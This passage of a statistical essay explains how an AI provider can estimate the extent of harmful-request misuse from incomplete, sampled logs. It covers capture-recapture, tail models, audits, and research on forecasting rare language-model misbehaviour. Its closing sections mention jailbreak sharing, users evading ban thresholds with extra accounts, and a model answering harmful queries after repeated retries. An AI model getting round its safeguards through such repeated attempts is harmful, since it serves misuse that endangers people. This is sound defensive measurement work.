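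If users' rates follow a gamma or lognormal distribution, the recording rate and the users' rates enter the likelihood only as a product. A service with a lot of misuse and little recording can therefore produce the same log as one with little misuse and thorough recording. Stoner and colleagues faced this problem with tuberculosis counts, and say that the analyst needs either some complete records or outside knowledge of the recording rate. They also warn that fitting the statistical model can't establish whether a variable affects the behavior or its recording. For example, one app may have fewer flags than another because its users misuse the AI model less or because the provider records less of what they do.

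| Unknown | Why the log is not enough | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Recording rate p | Mixed up with users' rates | Complete records for some users |
| Detection rate d | Also mixed up with users' rates | An audit of unflagged requests |
| False-positive rate f | False flags look like misuse | Human review of a sample of flags |
| Effect of bans | A cutoff looks like a light tail | Dates of bans |
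| Accounts per person | The log counts accounts | Payment details, devices or repeated text |

An exact power law is a partial exception, because the shape of its small recorded counts gives the estimate of p described earlier.

Harmful requests are so rare among unflagged ones that a random audit can easily find none. Suppose a log holds 100 million unflagged requests, of which 2,000 are harmful. A random audit of 20,000 would find 0.4 harmful requests on average. If it found none, the 95% upper limit on the number missed would still be about 15,000. An audit works better if it samples mostly requests that the classifier scored just below its cutoff, plus a few from everywhere else, and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

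### A worked log

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A provider with 100 million users records 1% of requests, bans nobody and has a perfect classifier. Its log for one month contains 15,100 harmful requests from 8,679 users:

| Recorded requests (illustrative) | Users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,540 |
| 2 | 615 |
| 3 | 190 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 5–9 | 144 |
| 10–19 | 55 |
| 20–49 | 28 |
| 50–99 | 8 |
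| 100 or more (largest: 1,100) | 7 |

These are roughly the numbers expected from the power law in the earlier example with 100 million users, so we know the right answers are 304,000 users who made at least one harmful request and 87 who made 1,000 or more.

The analyst can learn something before choosing a model for the tail. The 15,100 recorded requests imply about 1.51 million in total. Murai and colleagues give a formula for the average true count of the users who appear in a log:

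(average recorded count)/p − (1/p − 1) × (share of logged users with exactly one record)

Here that is 174 − 86 = 88 requests each, or about 760,000 in total. The other 750,000 came from users who don't appear in the log. So the log shows how many requests the unseen users made, but not how many people made them.

The naive analysis treats the recorded counts as complete. The power law fitted to them has α = 3.07 instead of the true 2.10, because the many users with one record dominate the fit. The other analysis uses the joint likelihood with p = 1%. In the table, "the top 1%" means the top 1% of users with at least one harmful request.

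| Illustrative results | Users with any request | Share of top 1% | Users with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, naive | 8,700 | 5% | 0 |
| Poisson-lognormal, naive | 8,700 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Power law, naive | 8,700 | 9% | 0.002 |
| Negative binomial, joint | 44,000 | 14% | 5 |
| Poisson-lognormal, joint | 320,000 | 47% | 70 |
| Power law, joint | 304,000 | 64% | 87 |

All three naive fits miss nearly every extreme user. Multiplying each recorded count by 100 also works poorly. It gives 98 users with 1,000 or more requests, which is close to the true number, but it leaves no users with fewer than 100 requests and puts the share of the top 1% at 29%.

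For the negative binomial (k = 0.000085) and the Poisson-lognormal (μ = −12.0, σ = 3.9), the naive and joint fits match the log equally well. They differ only in the true counts they imply, so no test of fit could show that the naive analysis is wrong. Nor could it detect an error in p. If the provider actually recorded 2% of requests, the lognormal estimate would fall from 70 users to about 29, but the fit would be the same.

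The log rules out the negative binomial, as in the earlier 1% example. The power law's log-likelihood is only about 4 higher than the lognormal's, and Vuong's test is inconclusive (V = 1.4, p-value about 0.16).

### Collecting better data

A provider that follows a random 1% of users in full, as described earlier, can also use their records to check p. If those users made 10,000 harmful requests and the ordinary log contains 100 of them, p is about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The full records and the ordinary log can go into the same likelihood, with R(y | x) equal to 1 at y = x for the users followed in full.

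Another design starts with a sparse log and records everything a user does after the first harmful request it catches. Internet engineers call this "sample and hold". The chance of y records is then

P(Y = y) = Σ P(X = x) × p(1 − p)^(x−y) for y ≥ 1

where the sum runs over every x from y upwards. With p = 1%, a user who makes 1,000 requests has about 900 on record instead of about ten. In the worked example, the provider would store about 650,000 harmful requests instead of 15,100, all from the same 8,679 users. Tune and Veitch found that this method does quite well for internet traffic, though their own "dual sampling", which can come as close as an engineer likes to recording whole flows, does better. They also show that counting all flows, including those with no recorded packets, makes the likelihood much simpler. An AI provider usually has that total already, because it knows how many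 accounts were active.

If the provider stores everything but can review only some users, it should review a larger share of the heavy ones. For example, it could review all 98 users with ten or more records, a tenth of those with two to nine, and a hundredth of those with one. Each reviewed user then gets a weight of one divided by their chance of selection. The weights remove the bias from unequal selection but can make the results unstable. If a reviewed user with one record had made 3,000 requests, that user would count as 100 people and 300,000 requests.

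Every user also needs some chance of being selected. Under the power law, about 295,000 of the 304,000 people who made harmful requests have no entries in the log, so a sample drawn only from the log would miss them. The provider needs a random sample of users with no entries as well.

### Counting the users who never appear

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by trapping some animals, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in later traps. With two lists, the estimate is the product of their lengths divided by the number of individuals on both. It assumes that the population doesn't change, the lists are independent, the analyst can match individuals between them, and everyone is equally likely to appear. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*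 (2024) warns that unequal chances of appearing can bias the result "in arbitrary ways".

Harmful requests violate the last assumption badly. Suppose two teams each record an independent 1% of requests in the worked example. Each would find about 8,700 users, and about 1,700 would be on both lists, which gives an estimate of 45,000 users instead of 304,000. The users on both lists are mostly heavy users, so the overlap makes the population look smaller than it is.

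A single list with repeat entries can also give an estimate. *Estimating the size of hidden populations from register data* describes the simplest method, which fits a zero-truncated Poisson distribution and calculates the number of missing zeros. For the worked log it gives only 12,000 users. Chao's estimator allows for unequal users but provides only a lower bound:

n + n₁² / 2n₂

where n is the number of users in the log, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers with one and two records. Here the bound is about 55,000. There is an upper limit too, because 750,000 requests can't have come from more than 750,000 unseen users. Without assuming a distribution, then, the analyst knows only that somewhere between 55,000 and 760,000 people made harmful requests.

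*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) shows that models can fit the same data equally well but imply different numbers of unseen animals. In one example, two different distributions of animals' chances of capture produce exactly the same pattern of captures over six rounds of trapping, but for every 100 animals caught, one implies 22 unseen animals and the other 15. In another, two common models produce almost identical patterns but imply 83 and 156 unseen animals, and only an enormous sample could show which model is right.

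Enforcement also complicates estimation, because being caught changes what people do. Tuoto, Di Cecco and Tancredi (2022), in *Bayesian analysis of one‐inflated models for elusive population size estimation*, studied 2,740 people charged in Italy in 2014 with exploiting prostitution, of whom 2,269 had been charged only once. If some of them stopped or became more careful after the first charge, the number with one charge is too high, and ordinary methods overestimate the number of unseen offenders. Their estimates of the total ranged from 3,895, under a Poisson model that allows for this effect, to 89,140, under a negative binomial that doesn't. Bans after a first flag would similarly inflate the number of users with one flag in a provider's log, and would make Chao's lower bound unreliable. Böhning (2022) compares two ways of modelling an excess of ones and notes that one remedy is to fit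 only the counts of two or more.

It is often better to estimate only the number of individuals whose chance of appearing in the sample exceeds some threshold, as *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) recommends. In the worked example, a user with 100 harmful requests has a 63% chance of being in the log. The estimated number of users with at least 100 requests is 1,100 under the power law and 1,150 under the lognormal, so it hardly depends on which model is right.

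The analyst can also predict how many new users a somewhat larger log would contain. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) discusses a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 for the number of new species in a second, equally large sample. The formula is n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ + …, where nₖ is the number of species seen exactly k times in the first sample. For the worked log, it predicts that recording 2% of requests instead of 1% would add about 7,050 users, which matches the power law's prediction. However, *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, reliable prediction is possible only up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows in proportion to the logarithm of that size. The logarithm of 15,100 is about 10, so predicting from a 1% log to a complete one,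 which is 100 times larger, would probably be unreliable without such assumptions.

### Reporting several models at once

A provider that reports both surviving models for the worked log could say that 70 to 87 users made 1,000 or more requests, and that the top 1% made 47% to 64% of the total. These ranges should also cover other plausible values of p, since p can matter more than the choice of model. Sampling error within each model needs its own interval, for example from a bootstrap.

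Averaging the models is risky. The usual weights are proportional to each model's likelihood, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the worked example, these would give the power law 98% of the weight, although Vuong's test can't distinguish it from the lognormal. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) warns that averaging "poses special risks" for estimates of very large events. One reason is that ordinary users can dominate the weights if the models are fitted to all users, so a model could get a high weight without describing the extreme users well. Tuoto and colleagues consider averaging suitable in general, but suggest that choosing one model may be sensible when the estimates are very far apart.

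A provider that has to prepare for the worst case could use the most pessimistic model consistent with the data. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) develops this idea for problems such as choosing the height of dykes. It takes the highest estimate from a set of plausible models. The result depends on which models are in the set, so the provider should list them.

### Beyond the largest count

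The largest recorded count in the worked log is 1,100, which means about 110,000 actual requests. The two surviving models agree well below that level but not above it:

| Requests | Expected users, Poisson-lognormal (illustrative) | Expected users, power law (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 70 | 87 |
| 10,000 or more | 3 | 7 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 or more | 0.002 | 0.04 |

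At a million requests, the two curves differ about twentyfold. Whether anyone could send that many depends on the provider's rate limits, so those limits are a better guide than either curve.

Sampling error also grows quickly, even if the tail is a power law. A generalized Pareto fit to the 98 users with ten or more records would give an extreme value index ξ of about 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.3. If the number of users grew tenfold, the largest expected count would rise by a factor of 10^ξ, which ranges from 3 to 19 across that interval. A lower threshold would narrow the interval but add bias, a trade-off that *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) also describes. In simulations for the terrorism study, the error in the estimated probability of a huge event fell with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as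 many events.

Two groups of AI researchers have tested similar forecasts on language models. Both extrapolate from a small sample to a much larger one, though they forecast how often a model misbehaves rather than how often people misuse it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They turn each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival function at the ten highest scores in a test set and extend the line to higher scores.

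When 900 test queries were used to forecast risk in a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A second set of forecasts covered the share of queries that would exceed a given probability when very few or none of the test queries did, which is much like forecasting S(x) beyond the largest observed count. These were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while a lognormal model fitted to all the queries was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The lognormal fitted average queries well at the expense of extreme ones, so this result is stronger evidence for fitting the tail separately than against lognormal tails.

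Tiny elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure by plain repetition. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sampled replies from an altered, less safe version of the model and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This method uses the same principle as oversampling heavy users and has the same requirement, which here means that the altered model must be able to produce every reply the original can.

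They then used these estimates to predict the worst query in a new set. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The 7,725 queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, and a random 30% were used to predict the other 70%. Most originals therefore had rewordings in both sets, and the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used to predict it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, by up to three orders of magnitude.

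### From queries to users

The same formula applies to users if F is the share who make at most τ requests and n is the number of users. Forecasts for users can also be tested on data left out of the fit. A provider could fit the tail to a random 1% of its users, forecast the largest counts among the other 99%, and compare the forecast with the complete record. This is the same hundredfold extrapolation as going from 900 queries to 90,000.

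But a random split can't test whether behaviour changes. Both groups of researchers assume that new queries come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare behaviours such as endlessly repetitive replies. It also limits its claims, describing its probabilities as reference measures for one artificial set of prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

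The tail is harder to extrapolate for users than for queries, because researchers can put the same query to a model 10,000 times, but a provider sees each user's month only once. People share jailbreaks, so one discovery can raise many users' counts in the same week. One operator can run thousands of accounts, in which case the formula's n should be the number of operators, not accounts. Users also respond to enforcement. If the provider bans accounts after 50 flags, some people will stop at 49 and others will open a second account, and a tail fitted before the rule existed can't predict either. Forecasting from one month to the next, and repeating this across a new model release or a rule change, would estimate the error more realistically than any random split of the data.

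The two kinds of tail also combine. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, a user who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. How rare a model's failures need to be therefore depends partly on how many users make that many attempts.
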